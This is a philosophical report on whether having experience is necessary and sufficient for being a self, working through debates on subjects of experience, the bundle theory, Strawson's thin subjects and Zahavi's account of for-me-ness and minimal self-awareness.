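# Is Having Experience Both Necessary and Sufficient for Being a Self?

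## The claim, and what "self", "subject" and "person" mean

In philosophy, a self is roughly what each of us refers to by saying "I". Philosophers have long disagreed about what a thing must be like to count as one. Many have required abilities such as thinking about oneself, remembering one's past and acting for reasons. A much less demanding view is that a thing is a self if and only if it has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. On this view, a self need not have self-awareness, memory or agency.

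The claim, which this report calls the experiential view, is more a family of positions than one author's thesis. Barry Dainton's *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves* (2015) defends a closely related view, that we are subjects of experience, beings whose nature depends closely on consciousness. Marya Schechtman's *Personal identity* (2017) uses the label "minimalist" for accounts on which identity consists in the continuation of bare sentience. Shaun Gallagher's *Conceptions of the self* reaches a similar position by noting that even when every unessential feature of a self is stripped away, people still have the intuition that something basic and immediate remains that deserves to be called a self. Gallagher's "minimal self" includes only what is accessible to immediate self-consciousness, but that is already more than some defenders of the experiential view would include.

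"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. The standard explanation comes from Thomas Nagel's 1974 article about bats, which proposed that a creature is conscious if and only if "there is something that it is like to be that ...". There is something it is like to taste chocolate or have a toothache, but presumably nothing it is like to be a teaspoon. A creature can meet this definition without intelligence or speech. Nagel thought that experience occurs in countless forms that humans cannot imagine, and that it is very hard to say what would count as evidence of it in simple organisms.

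The phrase "if and only if" combines two claims, that a condition is necessary and that it is sufficient. For example, having a child is necessary for being a parent, because nobody is a parent without one. It is also sufficient, because anyone who has a child is a parent. Living with the child is contingent, because some parents don't.

The experiential view comes apart into four claims, and a reader could accept some and throw out the rest:

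1. Experience is sufficient for being a self. Anything that has it is a self, however simple.
2. Experience is necessary. Nothing that lacks it is a self, however clever or well organised.
3. Self-awareness, memory and agency are contingent.
4. Experience also settles which later self is the same one as an earlier self.

Under the sufficiency claim, even a very simple mind is a self if it has experience. David Hume, in an example that Dainton repeats, asked his readers to imagine a mind simpler than an oyster's, with a single perception, such as hunger. Dainton argues that such a mind may well be logically possible. If it is, it is a self according to the experiential view, and anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the view. The necessity claim excludes anything that has no experience. A company may be a person in law, but few people suppose that it has experiences, and if it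 has none, it is not a self.

The contingency claim doesn't follow from sufficiency alone. Suppose that every experience involves some awareness of oneself, as many philosophers in the phenomenological tradition have believed. Experience would still be enough for being a self, but no self could lack self-awareness. A defender of the experiential view therefore has to show that experience can occur without self-awareness, and then do the same for memory and agency. On self-awareness, *The Sense of Self* (Dainton 2016) argues that people who take a sense of self to be essential to all consciousness may well be mistaken.

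The claim about identity over time draws on reasoning that goes back to John Locke's *An essay concerning human understanding*, from the late seventeenth century. Locke observed that what it takes for a thing to continue depends on what kind of thing it is. A lump of matter remains the same lump only while it keeps the same particles, but an oak can replace all of its particles and remain the same oak, because what makes it an oak is an organised life, and that life continues. By the same reasoning, if a self is fundamentally a thing with experience, its survival should also depend on experience. This doesn't prove the claim, because "self" might name a status that an animal has while it is conscious, much as "parent" names a status that a human being has. Having a child makes someone a parent, but she remains the same parent from one year to the next by being the same human being. So somebody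 could accept the first three claims and reject the fourth.

### Animals, persons, selves and subjects

Locke is also a useful guide to the neighbouring words because he distinguished several of them. A human animal (Locke's "man") is a living body of a certain form, and it lasts as long as one continuous life organises its matter. Being a human animal doesn't depend on reason. Locke retells the story of an old Brazilian parrot that reportedly answered a prince's questions like a sensible person. Even if the story were true, he says, people would still call the bird a parrot. A creature of human shape with no more reason than a cat would still be a man, though a dull one.

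Locke defines a person as a thinking, intelligent being that has reason and reflection and "can consider itself as ..." at different times and places. He adds that "person" is a forensic term, one used in legal and moral judgement, and that it applies only to agents who are "capable of a law" and can acknowledge past actions as their own. Locke ties this ownership to consciousness of the past, which most later readers have taken to mean memory. In present-day terms, a person is a being whom others can hold responsible and who can reasonably care about its own future.

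Locke defines a self differently, as a conscious thinking thing, whatever it is made of, that feels pleasure and pain and is "capable of happiness or misery, and so is concerned for itself". In his example, if someone's little finger were cut off and their consciousness went with it, the finger would be the self and would have no concern for the rest of the body.

Locke can be read in two ways on whether some selves are not persons. Rory Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, thinks that both words refer to a being with a reflective view of its own mind, which is a "self" from its own standpoint and a "person" from the standpoint of law and morality. Philipp Rau (2016), in *The Author, Not the Tale*, describes that reading and a second, on which calling a self a person is a kind of recognition that some selves have yet to earn. On the second reading, young children would be Lockean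 selves but not yet Lockean persons, because they feel pleasure and pain but cannot answer for what they do. Rau concedes that Locke never draws this distinction explicitly. I think most readers of the chapter would agree that the first reading fits the text better, because Locke calls "person" the name for this self and holds that nobody can perceive "without perceiving that he does perceive", so a Lockean self already reflects. The experiential view keeps the part of his definition about pleasure and pain and drops the requirement of reflection.

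A subject of experience is whatever has an experience. The term is meant to leave open whether a subject is a whole animal, a brain, a soul or something stranger. The first two claims of the experiential view are that every subject of experience is a self and that every self is a subject of experience.

Many writers use the word "self" to mean something else. Madden calls the noun's usage "anarchic", and three uses matter most here. In the first, a self is a unity of awareness, in which the sounds, sights and feelings of a moment belong together in one consciousness. In the second, it is a self-representation, the picture a being has of its own character and history. In the third, it is the agent who decides and acts. The experiential view is about selves in something like the unity sense. By contrast, Kenneth Taylor's *Selfhood as Self-Representation* defines a self as a creature that can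 represent itself in a special first-person way, and Rau identifies the self with a system of higher-level self-monitoring functions. Neither would count Hume's hungry near-oyster as a self.

### Whether the dispute is only about a word

If Taylor and Dainton mean different things by "self", they may not disagree at all. Eric Olson (1998) made this objection to the whole literature in *There is No Problem of the Self*. He collected eight accounts of what a self is, including an unchanging simple substance, the inner subject of one's experiences, the person himself, an unconscious brain mechanism, a bundle of experiences, and whatever one values most, which could be one's brother or piano. No single thing fits even most of the accounts, and Olson could find no common idea behind them.

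Olson argues that selves have no agreed definition, no agreed examples and no agreed typical features. "Mind" has no agreed definition either, but everybody agrees that beliefs and pains are mental and that earthquakes are not. He also rejects the reply that there are many kinds of self, each with its own problems. One might as well say that the "problem of property" includes both the law of ownership and the metaphysics of qualities such as redness. Olson recommended that philosophers stop using the word "self". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry avoided it because writers often use it without any clear meaning. Most philosophers kept using it, and Rau lists many books on the self from the following two decades.

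Olson's complaint is hard to fault as a warning, but it does not refute the experiential view. He demands that people say what they mean by "self", and the experiential view starts with a definition. Olson also wants an account of what makes something *someone's* self, and not just *a* self. On the experiential view, she is a self rather than the owner of one, so her self is just her.

That answer can have consequences that are hard to accept, as Olson's treatment of Galen Strawson shows. In a 1997 article Strawson proposed that a human being has many selves, one after another, each lasting a few seconds, like pearls on a string. Olson replaced "self" with "I". If Strawson is his self, then Strawson exists for two or three seconds, and a great many selves wrote his article, none of them contributing a whole sentence. The claim is harder to believe in this form. The same substitution turns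 the experiential view into the claim that each of us cannot exist without experience and needs nothing else of a mental kind. That could be false, so it isn't a mere stipulation.

There are at least three ways to give the view content of this kind. One is to read it as a claim about what we are. Madden prefers asking what we are to asking any question about "the self", and he explains why a definition cannot settle the matter. Suppose we discovered that we were Martians inside a machine that simulates human life. We would lose most of our interest in what human persons are, but still want to know what *we* are. The word "we" refers to something before anyone offers a theory, and a theory can be wrong about what it refers to. Here the chief rival to the experiential view is animalism, the theory that we are biological organisms. An organism can be alive without any experience, so if animalism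 is true, experience is not necessary for our existence.

We can also read the view as a claim about survival, about what someone wants to know when she asks whether she will still be there after an operation. Dainton relies on this reading in *The Phenomenal Self*. He finds that we can easily imagine living through the most dramatic changes of memory and personality, provided the stream of consciousness continues.

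The last reading concerns which things have interests, in the sense that something can matter to them. Locke thought that concern for one's own happiness comes unavoidably with consciousness. Strawson makes a related point in an unfinished draft, *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*. If, impossibly, there could be intense pain with nobody in pain, there would be no reason to stop it, because no one would be suffering. The sufficiency claim looks strongest on this reading. Things can matter to a creature that can suffer whether or not it can think about itself, and it seems odd to deny that there is someone there to be hurt.

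Some of these readings could be true while others are false. Hume's simple creature, for instance, could have interests without being the kind of thing we are. An animalist could accept that only conscious beings have interests but deny that we cease to exist when consciousness ends. So anyone arguing for the experiential view has to say which reading the argument supports.

### Having an experience and being able to have one

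The phrase "has experience" can mean either that something is able to have experiences or that it is having one now. In the same way, "Anna swims" can be true while Anna is eating her dinner, because it can mean that she is able to swim, whereas "Anna is swimming" would be false. The claim that having experience is necessary and sufficient for being a self depends heavily on which meaning is intended.

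Strawson's draft distinguishes three uses of "subject of experience". In the thick use, the subject is the whole human being or animal. In the traditional use, it is some inner mental entity. People who use the term in either of these ways usually assume that the subject continues to exist in dreamless sleep, when it has no experience. Strawson adds a thin use, in which a subject exists at a given time only if experience is going on at that time. He bets that thin subjects in humans last about three seconds at most. He says that introducing the term makes no disputable claim about reality, which seems right because nobody denies that while there is experience, something is having it. The dispute is over whether we *are* thin subjects. Strawson thinks that in one respect we are and in another we are whole human beings, since "I" does not always refer to the same thing.

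Dainton instead proposes that a subject has the capacity for consciousness, which it need not always exercise. If subjects must always be conscious, they cannot survive a period of unconsciousness, and he regards this as a good reason to look for another account. On his view, a sleeper remains a self through the night. But his view makes sufficiency harder to accept, because a brain that has just become able to produce experience would already be a self, even if it had not yet produced any.

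The reasons for holding the experiential view support different answers here. Someone moved by the thought about suffering will care most about actual experience, because being able to feel pain is not the same as suffering. Someone who wants to know what we are will find it very hard to believe that she stops existing whenever she sleeps without dreaming, which is a reason to require only the capacity for experience.

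## Whether every experience belongs to a subject

The main argument that experience is sufficient for being a self has three premises:

1. Every experience is someone's.
2. Whoever has an experience is a subject of experience.
3. Anything that is a subject of experience is a self.

It follows that wherever there is experience, there is a self. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Hume and his successors attack the first. Almost everyone accepts the second, but philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a subject is, which affects how much the argument proves. The argument relies most on the third premise because it is the only one that mentions selves.

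### Could there be an experience that nobody has?

Strawson calls the first premise the Subject thesis and thinks it is crazy to deny on its most natural reading. If there is something it is like, he argues, it has to be like that *for* someone or something. In *Radical self-awareness*, he gives the example of pain, which is a feeling and so cannot exist unless something feels it. He claims no more than this, so the feeler could be an animal, a soul or a process in a brain. Descartes likewise was certain in his *Meditations* that he existed as a thinker, but admitted that for all he yet knew he might be nothing more than his body.

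Hume is the best-known opponent of the view that every experience belongs to a subject. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he reported that whenever he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of perceptions. Madden repeats the exercise in an armchair with his eyes closed. He finds a hum of bodily sensation, a reddish-orange visual field, the sound of a distant engine and a stale taste of coffee, and none of these seems to belong to a subject.

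Failing to find an owner of experiences through reflection doesn't prove that there is none. Madden supplies a premise that would make the inference valid, namely that conscious experiences have no hidden nature, so reflection reveals everything about what they are. But anyone who thinks that experiences are events in the brain has to reject this premise, because reflection doesn't reveal neurons.

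Hume may also have looked for the self in the wrong place. When Wittgenstein argued in the 1930s that experiences have no owner, G. E. Moore objected that he had confused what I see with my seeing of it. Even if no person appears in what I see, a person may still be involved in the seeing. Strawson similarly says that the fact that an experience is for someone is not part of its content, so an inventory of the content can't be evidence against it.

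Bundle theorists still have to explain what makes some experiences mine and others yours. Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, suggested that people believe in an owner because all experience depends causally on one particular body. P. F. Strawson, Galen's father, objected that this is true only of *my* experiences, so Schlick needed the idea of ownership to explain it away. Madden thinks a bundle theorist can avoid this by saying "these experiences" instead of "my experiences".

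A harder case for the theory is one in which some experiences depend on one body and some on another. There might be one experiencer with two bodies, or two experiencers. The experiences depend on the same bodies either way, so ownership cannot be dependence on a body. The bundle theorist can reply that the experiences form one bundle in the first situation and two in the second, where a bundle is a group of experiences that directly affect one another. This reply seems coherent, provided that the relation holding a bundle together is causal. If the theorist says instead that the members of a bundle are *experienced together*, a critic can ask who experiences them together, which reintroduces an owner.

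Madden's main objection to ownerless experience is that it resembles the Cheshire Cat's grin, which stays behind after the cat has gone. A grin can't exist without something that grins. In reply to Descartes, the eighteenth-century physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg wrote that we should say "it is thinking, just as one says, it is lightning". Lightning needs charged particles and a difference in electrical potential, but no object does the lightning the way a cat does the grinning. Experience might likewise need suitable physical conditions but no owner.

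Other defenders of ownerless experience accept that a single spark of experience could occur alone in a void. The spark may have no owner even though we can't imagine it from the inside without imagining being the one who has it. Similarly, unseen trees exist even though we can't picture one without imagining how it would look to someone.

Strawson has a very similar thought experiment. Take the neural activity that constitutes your experience right now and imagine that nothing else exists. He says that there is still a subject, because whatever is enough for the experience is enough for someone to have it. So he and the defender of the lonely spark agree about what is there but describe it differently. When Madden asks whether experiences have a bearer, he means something that is distinct from the experience and that the experience by its nature depends on. Strawson's subject doesn't have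 to be distinct from the experience, and he ends up arguing that the two are identical. He is willing to let people say "subjectivity" where he says "subject", as long as they let him keep his own word. In the chapter *Metaphysics* of his book *Selves* (2009), he adds that readers are wrong to think Hume denied that there are even short-lived subjects.

The first premise therefore holds if it means only that every experience is felt and that whatever feels it exists at that moment. The idea of experience doesn't establish the stronger claim that every experience depends on some further thing, because it doesn't rule out the bundle theory or Lichtenberg's comparison of thinking to lightning.

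### The Buddhist denial of a self

Some present-day writers who deny that there is a self also reject the first premise because they deny that experiences need a bearer, as Benovsky does in *The Subject of Experience*. Buddhist philosophers are famous for denying that there is a self, but the Buddhist position that Joel Krueger describes in *The Who and the How of Experience* is more subtle. Buddhists hold that everything arises from causes and conditions and passes away, and that persons, like chariots and pots, have no fixed nature of their own. The seventh-century Indian philosopher Dharmakīrti combined this with the claim that consciousness is always first-personal.

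Dharmakīrti distinguished the subjective character of each passing experience from the sense of being one individual who lasts through all of them. He thought both are real features of mental life, but that it is a mistake to infer a permanent self from either. He compared a stream of consciousness to a candle, which gives light continuously, though it doesn't follow that its flame is the same from one moment to the next. Krueger thinks Dharmakīrti would have accepted brief subjects that arise and end with each episode of consciousness. If so, this form of the no-self doctrine is compatible with the first premise but challenges the idea that a subject is a lasting self.

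A more direct challenge comes from people who say they have had an experience with no subject. Philip Sullivan, a psychiatrist who suffered a head injury in a car accident, described an awareness that "had no I as its subject and no content as its object". Christian Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, replies that a subjectless experience is impossible, because undergoing one, let alone reporting it, presupposes that it was given to somebody. Sullivan's report describes how the episode seemed, and an experience in which no "I" appears could still be his, so the report doesn't refute Coseru. It bears more on whether experience always includes some awareness of oneself.

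### What sort of thing has an experience

Whoever has an experience is, almost by definition, a subject of it. It is harder to say which thing that subject is. Strawson prefers his thin subject, which exists only while there is experience, to the whole animal or a lasting inner self. A thin subject need not be short-lived. On Strawson's reading, Descartes believed in thin subjects because he thought that a mind consists of conscious thinking and could not exist without it, but he also thought that minds might be immortal. Strawson's view that human thin subjects last only seconds is a further claim about how our brains work.

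Strawson is a materialist, so he takes a thin subject to be a part of a human being, made of brain activity. He illustrates this with a set of party lights, wired so that each bulb flashes in a pattern that depends on the others. The brain is like the lights that are packed away until next year, while the thin subject is like the lights *in the process of flashing*, which no longer exist once someone pulls the plug.

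His argument for preferring this notion starts from the first premise. If knowing that there is experience is enough to know that there is a subject, then we can't build more into the idea of a subject than experience guarantees. A pain now guarantees that something feels it now, but not that the same thing existed yesterday or will survive a night of dreamless sleep.

Sydney Shoemaker, reviewing *Selves*, agrees that every experience must have a subject but sees no reason to think that the subject stops existing when the experience does. A man needs a spouse to be a husband, but if he gets divorced, he still exists and is just no longer a husband. In the same way, Louis (the ordinary man in Strawson's examples) may be a subject of experience while he is awake and not while he is sound asleep, and be the same Louis throughout. Strawson anticipated a version of this objection in the book.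 Someone could define a "thin eater" as an eater that exists only while it is eating, and thin subjects seem just as silly. Strawson answered that the definition alone can't show that thin subjects are important. Shoemaker replies that importance is beside the point, because Strawson hasn't ruled out that a thin subject is only a phase in the life of something longer-lasting.

Shoemaker seems right about this. If somebody is eating, it follows that there is an eater, but nothing follows about what happens to the eater when the meal ends. Strawson is right that experience doesn't guarantee a lasting subject, but it doesn't guarantee a fleeting one either, so he needs a separate argument. He thinks the unity of a present experience makes a thin subject a better example of a single thing than a brain or any ordinary object. A reader who already accepts brains and animals as single things will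 not find this persuasive.

Strawson's view that we are thin subjects in one respect and whole human beings in another also has a drawback. Shoemaker asks what "we" refers to in that statement. If it refers to the same things throughout, Strawson is saying that each of us is two different things.

None of this undermines the second premise, because something feels the pain, whether it is Louis or a brief burst of activity in his brain. But the argument for sufficiency now leaves open how long its subjects last, so the third premise has to be plausible for subjects of any duration.

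### Why Strawson counts a subject as a self

People who define a self by its ability to represent itself will accept the first two premises and reject the third. Strawson's answer starts from the ordinary sense of self and asks how much of it could be lost. In *The Sense of the Self*, a 1996 essay in the London Review of Books, he says that people naturally think of the self as a thing, as mental, as single, as having a personality, as distinct from everything else (including its own thoughts), and as a subject of experience. He adds that they probably also think of it as an agent.

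He argues that personality is not essential, because people sometimes experience themselves as a bare point of view with no particular character, yet keep their sense of being a conscious someone. This can happen through exhaustion, on waking up or in a hot bath, and it is common in severe depression.

Strawson uses his own case to argue that long duration is not essential. Writing in January, he was anxious about a lecture he had to give in March. He knew that the same human being would give it, but he had no sense that the self he experienced in January would. Shoemaker finds this hard to believe and says he can't conceive of such an experience unless it were pathological. Strawson's argument can survive that doubt because it requires only that a vivid sense of self confined to the present be possible.

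By the time of *Selves*, Strawson had also stopped requiring that a self be an agent or be distinct from the whole human being. A case in the earlier essay helps explain how he could drop agency. When their thoughts race out of control, many people feel like helpless spectators of their own minds, yet if anything they feel more like a single subject.

This leaves a subject of experience that is a single mental thing. Strawson then claims that selves exist if and only if something has the features that every genuine sense of self includes. He argues that thin subjects have these features and are therefore selves. Shoemaker points out that an ordinary person also seems to qualify. A person is a subject of experience with a mental life, and Strawson no longer requires a self to be distinct from the whole human being.

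Which of them wins that exchange matters little for the sufficiency claim, since there is a self either way. A bigger worry is that Strawson's method begins with creatures that have a sense of self. It can show what such a creature must take itself to be, but not that a creature without a sense of self is also a self. Strawson holds that being a subject doesn't require self-consciousness, and he wrote to the magazine to correct an editing error that had implied otherwise. He said that anything that can feel pain is a subject. So a mouse is a subject, but to say that it is also a self, he has to assume that having the right features is enough, whether or not the mouse can think of itself as having them. An opponent who thinks that selfhood consists in thinking of oneself in a certain way will deny that assumption.

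### Krueger's "who" and "how"

Krueger raises a different objection to the third premise. He agrees that experience has a first-personal manner, a "how", in that my experiences are given to me as they are to nobody else. But he denies that this requires a "who", a stable and enduring subject to whom the experiences are given. He argues mainly against the philosopher Dan Zahavi, who identifies a minimal self with the first-personal character of experience and says that this character stays the same while experiences come and go.

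Krueger asks what remains the same, and he finds two answers in Zahavi's work. One is that the minimal self is part of the stream of consciousness. But the stream changes constantly. Krueger argues that if the self is nothing apart from its experiences, then new experiences bring new selves, and Zahavi's view supports only a succession of selves.

The other answer is that the minimal self is a structure, the form that all experience shares. A structure could stay constant, but Zahavi calls this one a "pure, formal, and empty individuality" that every subject shares. Krueger objects that something we all share can't be what makes an experience mine. Zahavi responds that a self becomes a particular individual through its history and convictions. Krueger replies that those change too, that other people help to shape them, and that they can't explain the minimal self, which is supposed to exist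 before anyone has a life story. He concludes that experience yields at most a series of transient minimal selves.

Krueger's argument has a weak step, because constant change doesn't imply that there is a new thing at each moment. Locke's oak replaces all its matter and is still the same oak. A stream of consciousness might likewise be one changing thing, or it might be a series of different things, like Dharmakīrti's candle. Krueger needs a reason to count by momentary states instead of by streams.

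Krueger also sets a high standard for selves. In his argument, a self must be "a singularly unified, enduring, and unconditioned thing". Oaks are not unconditioned either, but they still exist. A defender of the experiential view can agree that nothing meets Krueger's standard but deny that a self must meet it. Even Krueger's own conclusion concedes much of the sufficiency claim, since it allows that there may be a self, however brief, wherever there is experience. On his view, though, I cannot assume that this self is *me* in the sense that matters when I plan for next year.

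### Whether the experiential dimension is enough

In *Phenomenal Minimalist Ontology of the Self*, Dmitry Tourko (2021) defends the third premise against philosophers who say that the self is an illusion. He states almost word for word the view that experience is necessary and sufficient for being a self. He replies to these philosophers mainly by distinguishing two ways of being real. Strong realism requires a real thing to exist independently and have its own causal powers, while reductive realism allows it to depend on other things and emerge from them. Tourko thinks that critics such as Thomas Metzinger, who regards the self as a model that the brain produces, have refuted only selves of the strong kind, so a self that depends on a brain can still be real.

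That reply works against anyone who argues that there are no selves because there are no souls. Tourko also argues that for mental things, appearing in experience is a way of being real. Even Pegasus is real as an idea or a hallucination, he says, and so the self that we experience is real too. This is much less convincing. The idea of Pegasus is real even though there is no winged horse, and our experience of a self might likewise be real even though there is no self. A better argument for Tourko's conclusion would start from the experience, not from the way a self appears in it. Nobody can be under an illusion without having experiences, and if the first two premises are right, whatever has those experiences is a real subject.

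In *Self-Experience and the Feeling of Being Oneself*, Philipp Schmidt (2021) goes further than Tourko and holds that being a self consists in experiencing oneself. On his account, no self exists apart from this experience, so there is nothing for the experience to misrepresent. This would make a subject's selfhood as certain as its experience, but only if every experience is partly an experience of oneself. Otherwise, his view allows for subjects that are not selves.

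### If the third premise fails

If only the first two premises are true, then wherever there is experience there is a subject, which might be a human being, a mouse or the simple hungry creature that Hume imagined. This is enough to support the experiential view as a claim about which things have interests, so much of the view's appeal remains even if we don't call the subject a self.

But the argument would no longer tell us what we are. An animalist can accept both premises and say that the subject of my experiences is an organism. It also would not follow that the subject of this morning's experiences is the subject of tonight's. To reach a conclusion about selves, one would have to show that a mere subject has everything a self needs. The most obvious thing it might lack is some awareness of itself.

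## Whether experience always includes some awareness of oneself

The phenomenological tradition holds that every experience includes some awareness of oneself. If that is right, no subject could lack such awareness. Dan Zahavi, whose account of the minimal self Krueger criticised, defends this view today. He means an awareness that exists before any reflection and is much thinner than reflective self-awareness, the ability to think of oneself as oneself. On his view, someone with a toothache has this thinner awareness even if they aren't thinking about themselves.

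In *For-Me-Ness*, Zahavi and Kriegel compare seeing an apple with remembering a banana. The experiences have different objects, and one is a perception while the other is a memory. But each is like something *for you*, and they call this common feature for-me-ness.

Anyone who thinks that experiences need subjects can accept for-me-ness in the undemanding sense that every experience is someone's. Zahavi and Kriegel make the stronger claim that an experience's being for me is part of what the experience is like, and that this holds for every experience.

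Zahavi's minimal self is only this for-me-ness. In *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, Zahavi (2018) explains that he isn't positing an owner of experiences who could be found apart from them. He calls this self minimal because a full human self includes much more.

### Why introspection might miss it

Hume looked inward and found perceptions but no self. Zahavi and Kriegel accept his observation but deny that it counts against them. They hold that for-me-ness belongs to how we experience things, so it isn't one more item in experience alongside the books, the computer screen and the half-empty cup of coffee. It can never occur alone, so Hume could not have found it by itself. People grasp the taste of lemon by noticing how it differs from the smell of mint, whereas they grasp for-me-ness by noticing what stays the same across experiences. Similarly, they say, every experience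 has some duration, but duration is not an extra sensation.

This explains how Hume could have missed for-me-ness, but it also makes the claim harder to check. People usually notice a feature of experience when it changes, and this one supposedly never does.

A second objection starts from the "transparency" of experience. When you try to attend to your experience of a lemon, you attend instead to the lemon's colour and shape. If experience reveals only the world, it seems to include no awareness of the experience itself. Zahavi and Kriegel reply with the example of blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual areas of the brain respond to things that they say they can't see. Since a blindsighted person might register the same colour and shape, they argue that conscious sight must differ in that the lemon appears *to someone*.

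The philosopher Fred Dretske held a stronger version of transparency, in which we are aware only of the world and never of our awareness of it. He concluded that none of us can know directly that we are not zombies, beings like us except that they have no experience. Zahavi and Kriegel take this conclusion as a reason to reject his version.

Blindsight shows that conscious seeing involves more than registering features, but the extra element might simply be consciousness, without any further awareness of the experience or of oneself. Raphaël Millière makes this point with an analogy in *Constitutive Self-Consciousness*. Red things and blue things are both coloured, but being coloured is not an extra colour that a red thing has as well as red. Likewise, all experiences have in common that there is something it is like to have them, but this is not an extra part of what any of them is like.

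Kriegel compares awareness of one's experience to the keystone of an arch, which is one stone among others but also keeps the others up. He thinks this awareness is one element of what the experience is like and also makes the other elements possible. Millière grants that experience could contain such an element, but we would need evidence of it. It also wouldn't be identical with the fact that there is something the experience is like, just as a keystone is not identical with the stability of its arch.

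For-me-ness has a modest and a robust reading. On the modest reading, an experience has for-me-ness if it contributes to what life is like for only one subject. On the robust reading, the subject's awareness of her experience is a further element in what the experience is like. Millière accepts that all experiences have for-me-ness on the modest reading, but he thinks "self-consciousness" is a misleading name for it. He finds the robust reading unsupported.

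Kriegel clearly holds the robust reading. Zahavi is harder to place, because he and Kriegel jointly call for-me-ness a constituent of what experience is like, while Millière takes Zahavi's own writings to express the modest reading. In one of Zahavi's thought experiments, Mick and Mack are exact duplicates with exactly similar experiences. An outsider would find no relevant difference in quality between their experiences, but only one set is part of Mick's life. As Millière observes, it doesn't follow that Mick's experiences have a special quality of being Mick's. What it is like for Mick to have his experiences is the same as what it is like for Mack to have his.

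### Zahavi's central argument

Zahavi doesn't rest his case on careful description of experience, because he accepts that people's intuitions about it conflict. He relies on an argument that he traces to several traditions, including German philosophy after Kant. Shoemaker gave a well-known version in 1968. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. We can reflect on our experiences and recognise them as our own.
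2. When we reflect on an experience, we make it an object, something distinct from the act of attending to it.
3. To recognise an object as myself, or as mine, I must find something true of it that I already know to be true of myself.
4. If I got that earlier knowledge by recognising another object, I needed still earlier knowledge to do so, and so on without end.
5. So I must have some awareness of myself that doesn't come from recognising an object, and I must have it before I reflect.
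6. I can reflect on any of my experiences, so all of them must already include this awareness.

An example from the physicist Ernst Mach helps with the third step. He once noticed a shabby-looking schoolmaster, then realised that he was looking at himself in a mirror. Seeing himself was not enough to make him aware that it *was* himself. He had to connect the man in the mirror with something he already knew about himself, and he could not have learned everything about himself from mirrors.

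The argument up to the fifth step is persuasive, but the last step doesn't follow. To stop the regress, we need some awareness of ourselves that doesn't depend on recognising an object, but we don't need it in every experience. Similarly, if everyone who told a certain joke had heard it from somebody else, nobody could have started telling it. So someone must have made it up, but it doesn't follow that everyone who tells it made it up.

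There might be a core of experiences that come to a person as her own, and others that don't. Some people see an example in thought insertion, a symptom of schizophrenia in which patients say that certain thoughts in their minds belong to somebody else. Zahavi rejects this interpretation because a patient who complains of such thoughts is still aware of them in a way that nobody else is. That may be a good reply, but it is separate from the regress argument, which is compatible with either interpretation. Hector-Neri Castañeda and Dieter Henrich, whom Zahavi lists as sources of the regress argument, thought that some consciousness involves no self.

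Joseph Schear proposed another way to avoid the last step. Perhaps an experience includes only the *potential* for its subject to become aware of it as hers. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that a potential needs something actual to explain it, as thin glass explains why a vase is fragile. For experience, they think the explanation is a familiarity that we have all along. If somebody knocks on your door, you may learn that you have a visitor, but you don't also learn that you are hearing a knock.

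Zahavi and Kriegel are probably right that the potential for reflection has an actual basis, but that basis doesn't have to be conscious. A person's ability to speak French depends on something in the brain that makes no difference to how they feel while silent. The last step of Zahavi's argument also applies only to creatures that can reflect. Zahavi and Kriegel ascribe for-me-ness to every creature that has experience, including many animals, but in an animal that never reflects, there is no reflection to explain.

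### Awareness of an experience, of oneself, and of an experience as one's own

Marie Guillot argued in 2017 that much of this debate confuses three kinds of awareness. Someone with a toothache may be aware of it in the special way that people are aware of their own experiences, which Guillot calls for-me-ness. She may also be aware of herself, the one who has the toothache, which Guillot calls me-ness. And she may be aware that the toothache belongs to her, which is mineness. Guillot thinks all three occur together in ordinary experience, but only for-me-ness is present in every experience. In thought insertion, she thinks, mineness disappears while me-ness and for-me-ness remain.

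Zahavi replies that ordinary experience includes less self-awareness than Guillot claims. When he runs for a bus, his mind is on the bus, and he isn't aware of his experiences as things he owns. He agrees that for-me-ness doesn't guarantee me-ness or mineness as she defines them. He has used "mineness" to mean for-me-ness, so he regards part of the dispute as verbal.

They do disagree about whether awareness of one's experience is already a form of *self*-awareness. Guillot says it isn't, because an experience and the one who has it are different things. Zahavi answers that philosophers have long used "self-awareness" for consciousness that is aware of itself. Dharmakīrti, who denied that there is a permanent self, used the equivalent Sanskrit term in that way. Zahavi also denies that the self and the experience are different things. Guillot admits her objection doesn't work against someone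 who denies this difference, but she says the denial needs an argument.

Zahavi cites an argument from Galen Strawson. Awareness is a property of a subject, and to be aware of a property of something is to be aware of that thing. So if I am aware of my own awareness, I am aware of myself. The case of Mach's mirror shows a weakness in this argument. When Mach saw his reflection without recognizing it, he was aware of a property of himself, his shabby appearance, and so in one sense he was aware of himself. But he wasn't aware of himself *as* himself, and critics who make self-awareness a condition of selfhood require that kind of awareness.

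### Whether there is any such feeling

Some philosophers look for for-me-ness and don't find it. Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, say they aren't sure they can find it. They hold that a genuine feeling of "me" would have to both contribute something to what an experience is like and present or refer to the self.

Several popular accounts of this self-awareness fail. My experiences are mine, but so is the activity in my liver. I know about my experiences in a way nobody else can, but that may be a fact about knowledge and not about how anything feels. A constant inner hum in the background of every experience would contribute to what experience is like, but we would still have to explain why it is a sense of *me* and not, say, a sense of *now*. Even if every experience came with the label "mine", I could still wonder whether it was really mine.

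Kriegel argues that people can't find the awareness he describes because it normally sits at the edge of attention, and introspection moves it to the centre. The peripheral awareness therefore no longer exists by the time anyone looks for it. Howell and Thompson object that the awareness survives the move and only stops being peripheral.

Those who doubt that experience always includes self-awareness suspect that reflection produces the sense of self it seems to reveal. A tennis player may have no sense of self while returning a serve, but find one when she thinks about the point afterwards. Concluding that it was there all along would be like concluding that a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever you open the door.

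Zahavi answers that if nothing in an experience marks it as mine, it is a mystery how reflection could make it seem mine. He adds that I would then be going beyond my evidence if I said "I have a headache" instead of "There is a headache". He also asks whether being joyful doesn't feel different from seeing joy in someone else's face.

Having an experience obviously differs from observing someone else have it, but this doesn't settle much. Letheby (2020), in *Being for no-one*, considers the example of nausea. Feeling sick differs from watching somebody else feel sick because one is a sensation in the body and the other is the sight of someone's contorted face. It doesn't follow that the sensation has an additional quality of being mine.

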